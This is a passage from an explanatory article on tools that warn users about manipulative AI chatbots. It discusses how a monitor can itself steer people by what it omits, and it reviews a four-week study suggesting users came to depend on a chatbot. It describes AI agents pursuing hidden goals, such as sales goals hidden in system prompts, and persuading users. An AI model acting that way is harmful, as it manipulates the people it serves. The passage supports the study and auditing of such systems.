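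Users could not have inferred this goal from the warnings, which may have been sensible. Koi found it by reading the code, much as an auditor would find a sales goal by reading a system prompt.

A warning tool can also steer people by what it leaves out, even if every alert is accurate. For example, an airline could offer a tool that flags sales pitches by rival airlines' assistants but ignores those by its own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a monitor like theirs as a second layer of persuasion and call for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot. The concern is greater because their alerts changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation.

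### Whether users learn anything that lasts

The developers of AI Watchdog and DISARM did not test people again after taking the tools away. The closest evidence comes from a study of misinformation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

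The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. But when people judged new items immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline was in spotting fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, also fell by 6.8 points over the month, though this could be due to chance.

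Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot. Boredom could also explain the decline, since no group judged news for a month without AI. The results give little sign that people were learning, but 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical of the chatbot and grew more confident in it. Some said it had taught them to identify true information.

What users learn from a tool may depend on whether it gives answers or asks questions. In an exploratory analysis of fake news items, people did better on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers examined many conversational strategies, so some correlations of this size could arise by chance. AI Watchdog's alerts prompt users to reconsider an exchange, while DISARM explains each tactic with an example from the user's own conversation, much as an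 inoculation lesson might.

Either approach could teach people something, but nobody has tested this for hidden goals. Researchers could let one group use a tool for several weeks, remove it, and then compare how well that group and people who never had the tool judge agents with and without hidden goals.
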